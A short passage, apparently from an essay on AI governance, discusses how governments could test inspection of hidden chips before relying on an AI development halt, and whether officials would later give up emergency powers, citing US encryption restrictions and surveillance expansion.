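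Governments could test a halt in a similar way before relying on it. Each side could hide some chips and see whether the other side's inspectors found them. This would show how well inspectors find chips, but not how many chips a dangerous project would need. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because, as they admit, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

It is harder to test whether officials would give up their powers when the danger had passed, and the history is mixed. The American government once restricted encryption software to keep it from criminals, and eventually dropped most of those restrictions after decisions by the courts and the executive branch. But after a wave of terrorist attacks with dynamite, Americans accepted an expansion of government surveillance.
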